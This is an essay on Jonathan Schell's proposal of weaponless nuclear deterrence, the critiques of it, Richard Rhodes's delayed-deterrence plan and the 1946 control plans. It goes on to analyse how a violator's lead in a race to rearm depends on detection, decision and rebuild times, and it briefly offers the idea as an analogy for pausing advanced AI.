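# Schell's weaponless deterrence as an analogy for governing advanced AI

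## Schell's 1984 proposal and its first critics

Weaponless deterrence is the idea that states could dismantle all their nuclear weapons and still deter one another from attack, because each could rebuild them. The American journalist Jonathan Schell, a staff writer at The New Yorker, proposed it in *The Abolition*, which ran in the magazine early in 1984 and came out as a book the same year. Strategists returned to the idea after the Cold War, often under the name of virtual nuclear arsenals. It also offers a comparison for advanced AI. An agreement to stop short of some dangerous level of ability would face a similar difficulty, because people would still know how to go further and a state that had paused could start again.

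### Deterrence, second strikes and latency

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more from the response than it would gain from the attack. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann gives three conditions for it. The defender must have the means to frustrate or punish the attack, there must be some chance that it would use them, and the attacker must believe that it will escape punishment if it holds back. An attacker that expects to be punished either way has no reason to hold back. The first two conditions work together. If the attacker would gain G from the attack and lose C from the response, and it puts the probability of a response at p, deterrence requires p × C to be larger than G. A small chance of losing a capital city can therefore deter an attacker more than the near certainty of losing a border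 post, which is why nuclear weapons deter even when the threat to use them is hard to believe.

One remaining weakness is that an attacker might hope to destroy the defender's weapons before anyone can fire them. States guard against this with a second-strike force, which consists of weapons that would survive a first strike and could still be fired in return, such as missiles on submarines at sea. By 1984 both superpowers had one. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser on defence to the British government, wrote in The New York Review of Books (October 1984) that neither could disarm the other, so whoever struck first "would be committing suicide".

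Nuclear latency is the possession of the knowledge, materials and facilities to build a bomb without having built one. Japan is the usual example. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Japan could make at least a crude device within a year. Fuhrmann describes three ways a latent state might deter rivals. It can threaten to build the bomb, which rivals would dislike even if nobody ever used it. It can threaten to build the bomb and then strike with it, which he calls deterrence by delayed attack. Or it can leave rivals unsure whether it already has a bomb. He counts Schell's scheme as an early statement of deterrence by delayed attack, though the threat simply to build the bomb also matters in it.

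### Why Schell looked for a smaller step

Schell had become famous two years earlier with *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which described what a nuclear war would do to cities and the human species. It ended by calling on people to "reinvent politics: to reinvent the world", and left that work to others. Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable* (1982), summarized the book as arguing that nuclear weapons had made war obsolete and world government imperative.

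In *The Abolition*, Schell attempted the work he had left undone. Zuckerman's review, *Nuclear Fantasies* (1984), describes the two positions he was trying to steer between. Albert Einstein had held that the danger would last until a world government did away with sovereign states. Bernard Brodie, one of the first American nuclear strategists, had held that safety lay in the fear of retaliation. Schell could accept neither position as it stood. The world, he wrote, "shows virtually no interest in founding" a government over itself. Deterrence defended a country by threatening an act that would destroy that same country, and he refused to support the use of nuclear weapons, or the threat of it, under any condition. He wanted to abolish the weapons while keeping sovereign states.

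Schell started from the stalemate that deterrence had already produced. States without a common government have traditionally settled their worst disputes by war, and a world government would settle them by law. Nuclear-armed rivals do neither, so their disputes remain unresolved. The US Department of Energy's abstract of *The Abolition* describes this stalemate as the first step towards a global agreement, the step on which Schell builds the rest of his proposal. If the superpowers had in practice given up trying to settle their quarrel by force, he could ask whether they still needed about 50,000 warheads to maintain the stalemate.

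### The argument

Schell's argument starts from the fact that nobody can unlearn how to make a nuclear bomb. As The New Republic put it in a 2020 review of a reissue of both books, he accepted that states would always live with the threat that knowledge poses. This is usually an objection to disarmament, because a state could sign the treaty, build weapons in secret and blackmail the rest of the world. Schell saw that the same knowledge also deters cheating, because the cheating state's rivals could rebuild their weapons too.

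If one state breaks the agreement and makes a few bombs, its lead lasts only until the others find out and rearm. It then faces the same threat of retaliation as before disarmament, so it has gained nothing and put itself back in danger. If it attacks during its lead, the others still retaliate, but later. A government that foresees this has no reason to break the agreement, so the stalemate holds even when no weapons exist.

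Schell compared this to chess, in which strong players end the game once they can see that the outcome is settled. In a world without nuclear weapons, he wrote in a passage that Fuhrmann quotes, the players would merely stop "four moves before checkmate rather than two". Every statesman would still see that "aggression leads inevitably to annihilation". On this view, the arms race had been a very expensive "gigantic educational device", as Schell called it, and states that had learned its lesson could give up their nuclear weapons.

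The world would gain time. Roy McFarlane, who reviewed the book for the peace movement's Peace Calendar in *The Abolition* (1984), traces this part of the reasoning to *The Fate of the Earth*. While warheads are on their launchers, humanity is moments from annihilation. If the warheads are removed, the delay is the time needed to put them back. If they are dismantled, the delay becomes the rebuild time, the time from a decision to rearm to the first usable weapon, which McFarlane estimated at months if not years. Because there would be no weapons to launch, a false alarm or panic could no longer start a nuclear attack.

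The reasoning gives stronger support to the claim that a violator could not keep a monopoly than to the claim that a short monopoly would be useless. Besides the victim's will to retaliate, p now has to include the chance that the victim's plants and engineers survive the violator's lead and finish rearming before the violator has what it wanted. Their survival is less certain than that of a submarine force because factories are harder to hide. Schell's chess players can stop early because neither can knock over the board in the meantime. Whether that is true of states depends on how fast each side could rearm.

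The idea predates the book. According to Christopher Ford's *Learning to Speak Disarmament in the Language of Security* (2009), Schell told a Yale audience in 2009 that he had reached it in a 1978 conversation with William Shawn of The New Yorker. Ford, who handled nuclear nonproliferation diplomacy for the George W. Bush administration, also points to a hint of it in the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American plan for international control of atomic energy. But in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010), he credits *The Abolition* with bringing the idea into modern debates about disarmament.

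### The parts of the scheme

Schell proposed first "to preserve the political stalemate" (quoted by Zuckerman) and "to freeze the status quo". The superpowers would leave their quarrel where it stood, presumably including the division of Europe, and build the later steps on that stalemate. Leon Wieseltier (1985), in *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism*, instead describes this stage as a freeze on arms at their present levels, perhaps because an arms freeze was the main demand of the American peace movement at the time. But Schell's own phrase is about politics. Unlike a halt to building weapons, which is a familiar first stage of arms control, a political freeze would require governments to stop pressing claims that some of them had pressed for forty years.

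The second part is the agreement to abolish the weapons, with an international inspection system to catch cheats. States would keep their sovereignty and their conventional forces. They could reach zero in stages. According to The New Republic, the early stages are to take the missiles off hair-trigger alert and then separate the warheads from the vehicles that carry them.

Once nuclear weapons were gone, states could build defences against them. When two states have large arsenals, a defence built by one tends to provoke the other into adding missiles to get through it. Wieseltier recalls that when the Soviet Union began work on missile defences around 1970, the United States put several warheads on each of its missiles. After abolition there would be no balance to upset, and a defence would only have to deal with whatever weapons a violator had hidden or built in a hurry. Defences would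 also make a violator's short lead less valuable, which strengthens the argument at its weakest point.

Under Schell's plan, nuclear powers would dismantle their warheads but keep the means to make them again. Without this capacity to rearm, the plan would be ordinary disarmament. The most important number in the plan is how long rearming would take, and the figure that entered the first debate came from a reader, John Clarke of the Bronx. He wrote in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Schell hoped technical experts could show that deterrence would remain credible if states were able to rearm "in about a month". By Clarke's account, the experts had not yet shown this.

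With no world police to enforce the agreement, states would keep to it because each knew that its collapse "would be to no one's advantage", in words Zuckerman quotes. McFarlane took Schell to be relying on a much weaker motive, fear of shame before the international community, and pointed out that the superpowers had shown little sign of shame so far. Schell may well have mentioned both motives, but only self-interest follows from the rest of his argument, and the plan would lose little without the appeal to shame.

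Schell meant all this to be temporary. The New Republic calls it a "way station" before tackling sovereignty and war themselves. Schell had earlier treated world government as a condition of abolishing nuclear weapons, but he now treated it as something that might come afterward.

### Reviews and replies

Zuckerman, who had spent some twenty years among the people who made nuclear policy, was unimpressed by the book. He thought Schell was moving "blindly in circles" over ground that others had explored long before, and he reduced the message to "agree to agree". He asked whose status quo the superpowers would freeze, who the "we" who would preserve the stalemate were, and how they would do it. These are fair questions, since a stalemate that suited Washington and Moscow in 1984 might not have suited Warsaw, and Zuckerman found no answers in the book. But he never mentions rearmament in his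 review, and he treats the plan as a treaty backed only by good intentions.

Clarke's letter was about that omission. He argued that nobody would write a book merely to recommend a treaty that almost everyone had been urging since 1945. The central claim of *The Abolition* was that nuclear weapons could deter without existing, and two of the first three reviews he had seen had ignored it. He asked Lord Zuckerman to explain why the claim was wrong, if it was.

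Zuckerman replied that he had no answer to the argument as Clarke described it, but that the nuclear powers were not prepared to dismantle their weapons. This was for various reasons, he said, one being that no country that had got rid of all its weapons could rearm in about a month. His claim about the nuclear powers is a forecast of what governments will do. It may be the best reason to expect that nothing will come of Schell's plan, and forty years later it looks sound, but it has no bearing on whether the plan would work if governments tried it. The claim about rearmament is relevant to that question, but Zuckerman gave no evidence for it. He was perhaps thinking of a country that had let its weapons industry decline, whereas Schell's states would deliberately keep theirs ready.

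Later American experience suggests that he had a point. The United States lost the ability to make plutonium pits, the cores of its warheads, when its Rocky Flats plant closed in 1989. Ford reports that it did not certify a new pit until June 2007, even though it still had thousands of warheads and the laboratories that had designed them. Ford had come up with Schell's idea independently earlier that year, while thinking about American plans for a smaller weapons complex that could resume production quickly. His version relies on equipment, materials and trained people "kept in readiness", and he says that knowledge alone would not be the deterrent. If that is right, the permanence of knowledge, with which Schell's argument begins, means that states can eventually rearm, but not necessarily within a month. Rearming quickly requires maintained plants, which a violator would also use.

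Wieseltier, writing in The New Republic, criticised Schell on different grounds. In January 1985 the Reagan administration had announced a "strategic concept" for its arms talks with the Soviet Union: deep cuts in nuclear arms, then a shift to defences against them, and eventually a world without nuclear arms. Wieseltier observed that this was Schell's plan in a different order. He wrote that Reagan owed Schell an apology, since Washington had mocked Schell as a dreamer and was now hailing the president as a visionary. He was mostly mocking Reagan. Wieseltier thought that a perfect defence of populations was impossible and that an imperfect one was not worth having. He allowed that Schell, by putting disarmament before defences, had avoided many of the technical objections to Reagan's plan, but he thought it would take a miracle to reach the agreement to disarm.

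Wieseltier's comparison lists the freeze, the agreement and the defences but omits the capacity to rearm. Reagan hoped that defences would free the world from deterrence, whereas Schell meant to keep deterrence without the weapons and to add defences as an extra layer of safety. Both wanted the same world in the end, but Reagan's version had nothing to fall back on if some weapons got through the defences.

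Wieseltier's other charge is harder to dismiss. In his second book, Schell asks who ever said that the world needed a government to deal with nuclear weapons, or that deterrence had nothing to teach. Wieseltier replied that Schell himself had said both in his first book, and that a political writer who changes his mind owes his readers an explanation. Schell's position on world government changed less than it appears, because he had only postponed the goal. But he had moved a long way on deterrence, from refusing to support even the threat of nuclear use to proposing a peace that depended on everyone remaining able to carry out such a threat.

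McFarlane, writing from the peace movement, objected that the plan rested on "the continuation of a policy of deterrence", and he suspected that Schell had chosen this route because military planners might accept it. In Schell's first book, the time needed to rebuild weapons had been a way to move humanity back from the edge, but now it served to assure governments that they had "a way out" if disarmament broke down. Schell quotes Einstein's remark that the atom had changed everything except our modes of thinking, and McFarlane thought the plan was an example of the old mode. That description is accurate, and Schell would hardly have denied it, since he said he was starting from the world as it was. They disagreed about whether states have to think differently before they give up the weapons or can learn to afterwards. McFarlane did not claim to have an alternative, and he gave Schell credit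 for having at least offered a plan.

### What Schell kept and what he dropped

After the Cold War, Schell no longer led with the argument about rearming. In the introduction to *The Gift of Time* (1998), he bases the case for abolition on a change in politics. For forty years, the standard objection had been that a closed Soviet Union would never admit inspectors, but the Soviet Union no longer existed. He also calls deterrence a "suicide pact" and finds no use for a weaponless form of it.

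Schell returned to the older idea a decade later in *The Power of Abolition*, a reply to the analysts George Perkovich and James Acton, who had studied how states might abolish nuclear weapons safely. They had not considered what would happen if a great power broke the agreement. If Russia did so, Schell wrote, neither the United States nor anyone else could stop it except by returning to nuclear arms. He added that the latent capacity of nations "can never be entirely erased", so the work should continue "below zero", with further measures to strengthen the ban and eventually a law making mere possession a crime against humanity.

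In 2010 Schell was more guarded. In *Reaching Zero*, an essay for The Nation, he wrote that deterrence would persist even at zero, because the knowledge that let a cheat break the agreement would let everyone else respond in kind. He therefore saw the move from a few hundred weapons to none as a gradual change, which would continue past zero as law and custom hardened against the bomb. But he no longer wanted "overelaborate schemes of nuclear rearmament", and thought that the threatened countries' conventional forces "would surely suffice" in a crisis. He dropped both the month-long timetable and the policy of keeping factories ready. He hoped that the abolition of nuclear weapons would one day be as settled as the abolition of slavery, and that deterrence would then end for good.

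This is hard to reconcile with what he had told Perkovich and Acton. Conventional forces might well be enough against a small state with a few hidden bombs, but by his own account they would not be enough against Russia. If the world had let its weapons plants decay, it would have to start rearming from scratch after a Russian breakout.

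## Richard Rhodes's version: a longer delivery time

The American historian Richard Rhodes was building his case for abolishing nuclear weapons around a timetable for rearmament while Schell was backing away from such timetables. Rhodes won a Pulitzer Prize for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), the first of his four books on the nuclear age. He explained his plan in two 2023 podcast interviews, one with Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*) and one with Joseph Walker (*Richard Rhodes — The Making of the Atomic Bomb*). Rhodes asks how long a state would need to deliver a nuclear weapon, whereas most people ask whether it has any. Even a missile on alert takes some time to arrive, and he treats disarmament as a way of making that time longer.

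### Walking the weapons back

A missile fired from Missouri reaches Moscow in about 30 minutes. To lengthen that time, Rhodes told Walker, "you walk them back". States first take the warheads off their missiles and put them in a building beside the silo. Once inspectors have confirmed that everyone has done this, the warheads go to a store ten miles away, or twenty in the version he gave Walker. Delivery now takes about three hours, because a crew has to fetch the warhead and mount it again. The process continues until no weapons remain and states have only the knowledge and the materials. Delivery then takes about six months. These round numbers are illustrative. Rhodes told Patel that the final delivery time might be a year, and he also said a year in a 2007 talk at the Carnegie Council in New York.

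Arms controllers call the early steps de-alerting, which *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Bailey and Barish, 1998) defines as considerably lengthening the time needed to launch. Rhodes extends this process to zero nuclear weapons. He calls the result delayed deterrence, a phrase he credits to Sam Nunn, the former US senator who was then campaigning for abolition with George Shultz and Henry Kissinger.

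Rhodes expects states to use the months to stop a violator. They would try diplomacy first, then conventional war, and if both failed, they would build bombs of their own. At worst, he told the Carnegie Council audience, the world would end up where it already was, with missiles ready to launch on warning. But the violator might rearm first, and until other states caught up, the world would be worse off than before it disarmed.

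He thinks deterrence would survive the delay because it depends on how certain a response is and hardly at all on how fast it comes. As in Schell's scheme, the delay does no harm unless it makes the response less likely. This is plausible at three hours, when the warhead exists and the only doubt is whether it would survive an attack on the store. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who favoured de-alerting, took that doubt seriously enough that he would not recommend unilateral steps that left the forces easier to destroy. At six months the warhead does not exist, and the doubt, as with Schell's plan, is whether the victim could still rearm. Between three hours and six months, the delay changes from the time needed to transport a weapon to the time needed to make one, though Rhodes describes one smooth process.

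Rhodes also wants delayed deterrence to prevent large conventional wars, not only nuclear attack. He told Walker that wars since 1945 have killed one or two million people a year, far fewer than at the height of the Second World War, and he credits nuclear weapons with the decline. He believes the mere possibility of rebuilding them would continue to deter large conventional wars. This is a problem for his plan, because a coalition that attacked a violator with conventional forces would be starting such a war and giving the violator its best reason to finish the bomb.

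### The plan of 1946

Rhodes says he found all this in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the American plan for international control mentioned earlier, formally titled *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). A board of five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, wrote it, and J. Robert Oppenheimer taught the others the physics. As Rhodes summarised the plan for Patel, each country would develop its own nuclear industry and admit inspectors at any time. If one country began to build bombs, the others would learn of it at the next inspection and have six months or a year to respond.

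The board had considered a scheme much like this one and rejected it. Its members concluded unanimously that inspection could not provide security while nations ran their own dangerous plants. The same plants could be used for power or for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions from activities that were legal in themselves. A single gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need about 300 inspectors. They would also have to look for methods they might never have heard of.

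The board therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own the uranium and run every dangerous plant. This would make the inspectors' task much simpler, because any such plant outside the Authority's control would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The Authority would also do its own research, so that its staff knew at least as much as anyone trying to evade them.

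A government could still send soldiers to seize the Authority's plants on its territory, and the board did not think guards could stop it. The board proposed instead to spread the plants among nations so that no country had an advantage. In the Acheson-Lilienthal report, "the real protection" is that other nations would have similar plants within their own borders and could seize those in turn. The board estimated that after a seizure a country would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. This is the hint of Schell's idea that Ford noticed. But the plan depended heavily on the Authority, which Rhodes's retelling leaves out, relying on the inspectors instead.

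He fills the gap with an idea from Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had advised the bomb-makers at Los Alamos. Bohr wanted what he called an open world, in which states would keep no secrets from one another about such work. Rhodes told Walker that Bohr's model was science, where people publish their findings and others build on them. In an open world, secrecy would itself be a warning, even before inspectors found what a government was hiding. Patel recalls an example from Rhodes's first book, in which Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the leading American physicists stopped publishing. But openness demands much more of a government than a right of inspection does, and it would also show any future attacker which factories to destroy first.

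### Baruch's punishments

In March 1946 President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations. In Rhodes's account, Baruch spoiled a good idea. He asked Oppenheimer where the army was, and Oppenheimer answered that building a bomb would be an act of war. Rhodes says he meant that the other countries could then arm themselves as needed. Baruch "didn't get it" and added an army to the plan.

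In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and wanted no member of the Security Council to be able to veto it. The speech does not include an army. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, adding enforcement was his one major change to the board's plan. The board had deliberately left it out because it did not want to suggest that it mistrusted the Soviet Union.

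Baruch's reason was that time was short. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the delegates. He estimated that a country that seized a plant could have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The board's estimate was close to his, but it was for a useful number of bombs rather than the first one. Baruch conceded that nobody would start a war with only one bomb.

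Baruch's change altered the response a violator had to fear. Under the board's plan, other countries could take over the plants on their own soil without asking anyone's permission. Under Baruch's, they would act together against the violator, and could outvote and punish even a great power. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, refused to give up the veto. Five days after Baruch's speech, he proposed banning the weapons first and discussing controls afterwards. The UN's atomic energy commission adopted the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (New York Herald Tribune, reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*), but the plan had failed by early 1947.

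Rhodes also blames Baruch for insisting that the United States keep its bombs until everyone else had signed, but the board had never proposed giving them up at the start. It assured Washington that American plants would remain on American soil throughout the transition, leaving the country "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down. The Soviet Union probably wouldn't have accepted the gentler version either. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. Baruch made it easier for them to refuse, but Rhodes gives Patel a better explanation, which is that no major power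 would let another keep a monopoly on the bomb.

### Whether Rhodes owes the idea to Schell

Rhodes credits Oppenheimer, Bohr and Nunn for his idea, but does not mention Schell. He told the Carnegie Council that he had already argued in his first book that states could safely give up their weapons if they kept the ability to build them. That book came out two years after *The Abolition*, so he could have taken the idea from Schell, but both men could equally have found it in the 1946 report.

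One passage in the first book comes very close to Schell's image of the chess players. Rhodes writes that Bohr wondered whether statesmen might "adjourn the game when the stalemate revealed itself" and leave the later moves unplayed. The Nation's *A Colder War*, a review of Rhodes's third volume, *Arsenals of Folly*, quotes the sentence with approval. Schell wrote that review, according to The Week's *Arsenals of Folly*, a round-up of reviews of the book. He did not mention in it that he had used much the same image.

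Rhodes planned to deal with abolition at length in the last of the four volumes, *The Twilight of the Bombs* (2010). Two reviews of it, Perkovich's *Book Review* (2010) and Kilian's *The Fool's Protection of Nuclear Arms* (2011), don't mention Schell. This is only weak evidence that the book doesn't discuss him, since reviewers leave out most of what is in a book. As Kilian describes it, the volume ends with a proposal for "public safety", modelled on public health, in which countries would keep track of nuclear materials together and disarm troublemakers by force if necessary. Rhodes also predicts that possessing a nuclear weapon will become a crime against humanity, a law that Schell had come to want as well. These ideas are surprisingly close to Baruch's, given that Rhodes thinks Baruch ruined the plan. Perkovich admired the book's history but found its optimism unconvincing, because several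 governments still see power and security in their weapons.

### Patel's objection

Patel thought Baruch had a point. He said the Second World War took five years or more. If the Soviet Union had begun to build a bomb, the other countries would have needed time to find out, then to try diplomacy, then to fight, before they turned to their own weapons. By then the Soviet Union might have had the bomb.

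Suppose, for example, that every country needs six months to build a bomb, and that the others discover a violator one month after it starts. They negotiate for three months, fight for two, and only then restart their factories. By that point the violator has finished its bomb, and for the next six months no other country can retaliate with one.

Rhodes replied that the countries would not be starting to develop a weapon, because everyone would have developed it already. He then brought up the longer delivery times and said the plan required openness. It would not have worked in 1946, when the means of surveillance did not exist, but he thought it could work now, with satellites and a worldwide detection system.

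None of this deals with the delay that worried Patel. Existing designs speed up the violator as much as anyone else. Better surveillance shortens the month before discovery, but even if the others knew on the first day, they would still be five months behind by the time they had tried diplomacy and war. The trouble is the order of the steps, since Rhodes told both Patel and the Carnegie Council that rebuilding would come last, after everything else had failed.

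Nothing else in Rhodes's plan requires the others to negotiate before they restart their factories. If they restarted them on the day of discovery and negotiated at the same time, they would be one month behind instead of six. This would have been a good answer for Rhodes to give, but a false alarm could then set everyone rearming, and the months he wanted for diplomacy would be spent in an arms race.

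### What inspectors can see

Even this repaired version depends on early discovery. Rhodes also overstated the number of nuclear weapons, telling Patel that the world still had 30,000 to 40,000. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks the arsenals, estimated about 12,500 at the start of 2023, the year of the interview, and about 12,200 two years later. The error doesn't weaken his argument, since fewer warheads would be easier to dismantle.

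His other mistake matters more. Patel asked what share of the warheads the International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for. Rhodes answered "All", and added that its inspectors may go anywhere without asking the government, though he allowed that North Korea was an exception. The Agency does not count warheads. It mainly checks that countries which have promised not to build nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them, and agreements limit where its inspectors may go. In the nuclear-armed states it sees only some civilian sites and materials. American and Russian inspectors did count some of each other's deployed warheads under the New START treaty, but those visits stopped in 2020.

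The detection system Rhodes described to Patel would not find a bomb factory either. He said its instruments in Australia could pick up 50 pounds of dynamite exploded in England. Such instruments detect explosions, so they would reveal a nuclear test, but a state may not need to conduct one. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design.

Rhodes had been more careful in 2007, when he told a Carnegie Council audience that inspections could not solve the problem, because the plutonium for a bomb is about the size of a drinking glass and very easy to hide. He suggested keeping the last few weapons as a small stock under international control, taken apart and stored in several places, to deter anyone who had held some back.

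Hidden warheads are harder to deal with than hidden factories. In 1946 only the United States had bombs, so the board could concentrate on how long another country would need to make them. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons. If one of them secretly kept ten, it would be hours from using a bomb while everyone else was six months away.

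## Would it hold? The rearmament race and the evidence from latent nuclear states

### The violator's lead

A hidden bomb is an extreme case of a timing problem that affects every version of the plan. The violator's lead, when it alone has a usable weapon, depends on how soon the others discover the breakout (the detection delay), how long they then take to start rebuilding (the decision delay), and how fast each side can build:

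*lead = detection delay + decision delay + responder's rebuild time − violator's rebuild time*

Suppose both sides need six months to rebuild, detection takes two months and the decision to respond takes one. A violator that starts on 1 January has its first bomb on 1 July. The responder finds out on 1 March, starts on 1 April and finishes on 1 October, so the violator's lead is three months. If the responder instead spends four months on diplomacy after finding out, which is the delay that worried Patel, it finishes on the following 1 January and the lead is six months.

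If both sides take equally long to rebuild, the length of that time does not affect the violator's lead. If both needed two years instead of six months, the lead would still be three months, but the responder would have twenty-two months instead of four between discovering the breakout and facing the violator's first bomb. Rhodes's longer delivery time therefore allows more time for diplomacy without shortening the lead. Zuckerman's doubt that any country could rearm in a month also matters somewhat less, because the lead would be the same if everyone took a year.

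Unequal times do not cancel, as the last two rows below show (all figures are in months).

| Case | Detection | Decision | Responder's rebuild | Violator's rebuild | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both need six months | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Responder tries diplomacy first | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both need two years | 2 | 1 | 24 | 24 | 3 |
| Responder is twice as fast | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Violator has secretly made parts in advance | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

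Longer rebuild times also increase the delay caused by differences in efficiency. A responder that takes a quarter longer to rebuild than the violator falls six weeks further behind if the violator needs six months, and six months further behind if the violator needs two years.

### Crises and the race to rearm

Schell and Rhodes mostly imagine a single cheat whom the others catch. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found deterrence theory, worried more about a major war between disarmed states. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he pointed out that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented and used them before the war was over. States fighting a future war would not have to invent them first.

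Once a major war looked likely, every responsible government would have to assume that the others were rearming, so it would rearm too, without waiting for an inspector's report. The outcome would depend on who started first and who built faster. Schelling argued that when people asked in the 1970s whether India had the bomb, they meant whether it could make one. The useful question about any country was therefore how many weapons it could have by what date.

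He saw several ways a rearmament race could end. The first state with a weapon might use it on the enemy's laboratories and factories while demanding surrender. It might threaten to do so unless the enemy let in teams to find and destroy them, or it might strike at the enemy's leaders. The two sides "might, just might" agree to rearm together, building only small arsenals under the supervision of the inspectors who had been policing disarmament. But he expected the urge to strike first to dominate and concluded that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis".

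In this account, fear that a rival might rearm is enough to start the race. Acton (2016) therefore looks for conditions in which states would have little reason to rearm out of such fear. Those conditions are harder to meet when states can rearm at different speeds. Ford observes in *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, an essay on his New Paradigms Forum website, that a state that expects to rebuild more slowly than its rival can make up the difference only by starting earlier. He compares this to 1914, when Germany's war plan required victories before Russia had finished mobilising, so one country's mobilisation practically committed the others to war.

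The political scientist Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on virtual nuclear arsenals, thought this too gloomy and considered it "highly unlikely" that states would plan to launch weapons as fast as they reassembled them. Ford saw no basis for Mazarr's confidence, since a state that had won the race could lose its advantage by waiting. Blair suggested that the first weapons back on alert would steady the rest of the process. Ford noticed that Blair was conceding that ready weapons are steadier than dismantled ones, even though he advocated de-alerting.

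Schelling's own evidence supports a better reply. He counts about eight wars since 1945 in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and nobody used them. The United States failed in Vietnam and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan, so a government can lose a war without resorting to nuclear weapons, which Schelling had wondered about. But a race to rearm during a great war would be much more dangerous. North Vietnam had nuclear-armed friends and was not months away from a bomb of its own, and neither superpower was fighting for its survival.

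### Fast factories and slow governments

If every state fears being slower to rebuild its weapons, every state will try to get faster. Ford (2011), in *Weapons Reconstitution and Strategic Stability*, calls this a "racing race". States would still compete in nuclear technology after abolition, but they would compete to rebuild fastest. They might choose warheads that are easy to assemble over ones that perform better, or store finished parts. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn had noted a similar choice with tanks. The best turret for the M-60 was a single casting, but only a few foundries could make one, so a country preparing to expand tank production suddenly would do better with a turret made in several pieces.

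The competitors would start with unequal capacity to rearm. Russia continually remakes its warheads, while the United States built its own to last and maintains them, so Russia can probably make many more plutonium pits a year. A treaty could in principle set a common rebuild time. Ford doubts this would work, because the treaty would have to cover secret warhead designs, delivery systems and military procedures, and a new invention could change any of them.

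Governments may take longer to decide to rearm than factories take to build the weapons. David Kay, a former weapons inspector in Iraq, argued that leaders avoid finding violations when the consequences would be unpleasant. Allied inspectors between the world wars ignored evidence that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles. Under weaponless deterrence, finding a violation would have worse consequences than usual because it would oblige governments to rearm. Peter Wilson, a defence analyst, asked what American president would restart weapons production if that might set off rearmament around the world. Ford reports both concerns, which suggest that the one month allowed for a decision in the example above is optimistic.

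Ford's most fundamental objection would apply even if the lead were zero. Schell assumes that a state gains nothing from the bomb once its rivals have it too. But a country that fears a neighbour's much larger army might rather see everyone rearm than face that army without the bomb. The threat that others will rearm therefore gives it little reason to keep the agreement. Ford adds that anyone who worries about breakout has already accepted that states may want the bomb for reasons other than matching someone else's. An alliance or a reliable system of collective security could remove this country's motive, but it would then be providing much of the restraint that Schell expected the factories to provide.

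### Waltz and Mazarr on virtual arsenals

In Schell's disarmed world, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". Kenneth Waltz, an international relations theorist who credited nuclear weapons with keeping the peace, rejected this in Mazarr's 1997 book. In a passage that Ford quotes, he wrote that factories "cannot deter factories from producing their goods". Only finished weapons could deter. An aggressor might seize a city such as Hamburg while the victim was still rebuilding its weapons. Once the victim had a bomb, it would have to threaten nuclear war to recover one city, and the aggressor might not believe the threat.

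Strategists worried about Hamburg throughout the Cold War, even though NATO had thousands of warheads. Weaponless deterrence makes the problem worse, because the defenders must first rebuild their weapons and an aggressor can take the city before it faces any nuclear threat. Waltz also thought that a latent power could not protect its allies. The physicist Sidney Drell and the geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz disagreed, and proposed that states unable to rebuild could ally with states that could. Such an ally would still have to survive until its partner had rebuilt.

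In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* (2010), Waltz made the simpler objection that a sensible nuclear power would "cheat" after agreeing to go to zero. Warheads are small and easy to hide, and since some states might cheat, all would have reason to. A serious threat would then start a "mad scramble to rearm". If he was right, however, no cheat could be confident of a monopoly, because its intended victim would probably have a few hidden bombs too. That uncertainty might deter an attack, but the world would have small secret arsenals and no settled rules for controlling them, which is far from what Schell wanted.

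Mazarr wanted to keep much more than the factories. His virtual arsenals would store warheads, missiles, guidance sets and nuclear material separately, and a state could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. This would make nuclear weapons marginal to politics while leaving governments a deterrent they could trust.

By the formula, rebuilding in two weeks gives the violator no shorter a lead than rebuilding in six months. If inspectors took two months to notice, a violator who rebuilt in two weeks would have finished long before. The advantage of Mazarr's proposal is in detection, because inspectors can watch a declared store every day. If they raised the alarm at once and governments acted on it, the lead might shrink to days, but inspectors could not watch a store they did not know about. Ford also quotes Mazarr as calling unequal reaction times "perhaps the most serious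 challenge" to the idea.

### Striking the plants first

Mazarr answered that a "truly survivable" virtual arsenal would deny a violator any significant advantage from its lead. Schell had set the same requirement in *The Abolition*, that a first strike must not be able to destroy a nation's capacity to rearm. If the victim's plants are dispersed and protected, a violator with a few bombs can do terrible damage for three months, but it cannot prevent retaliation. A short lead is therefore useless to any government that expects to still exist when the lead ends.

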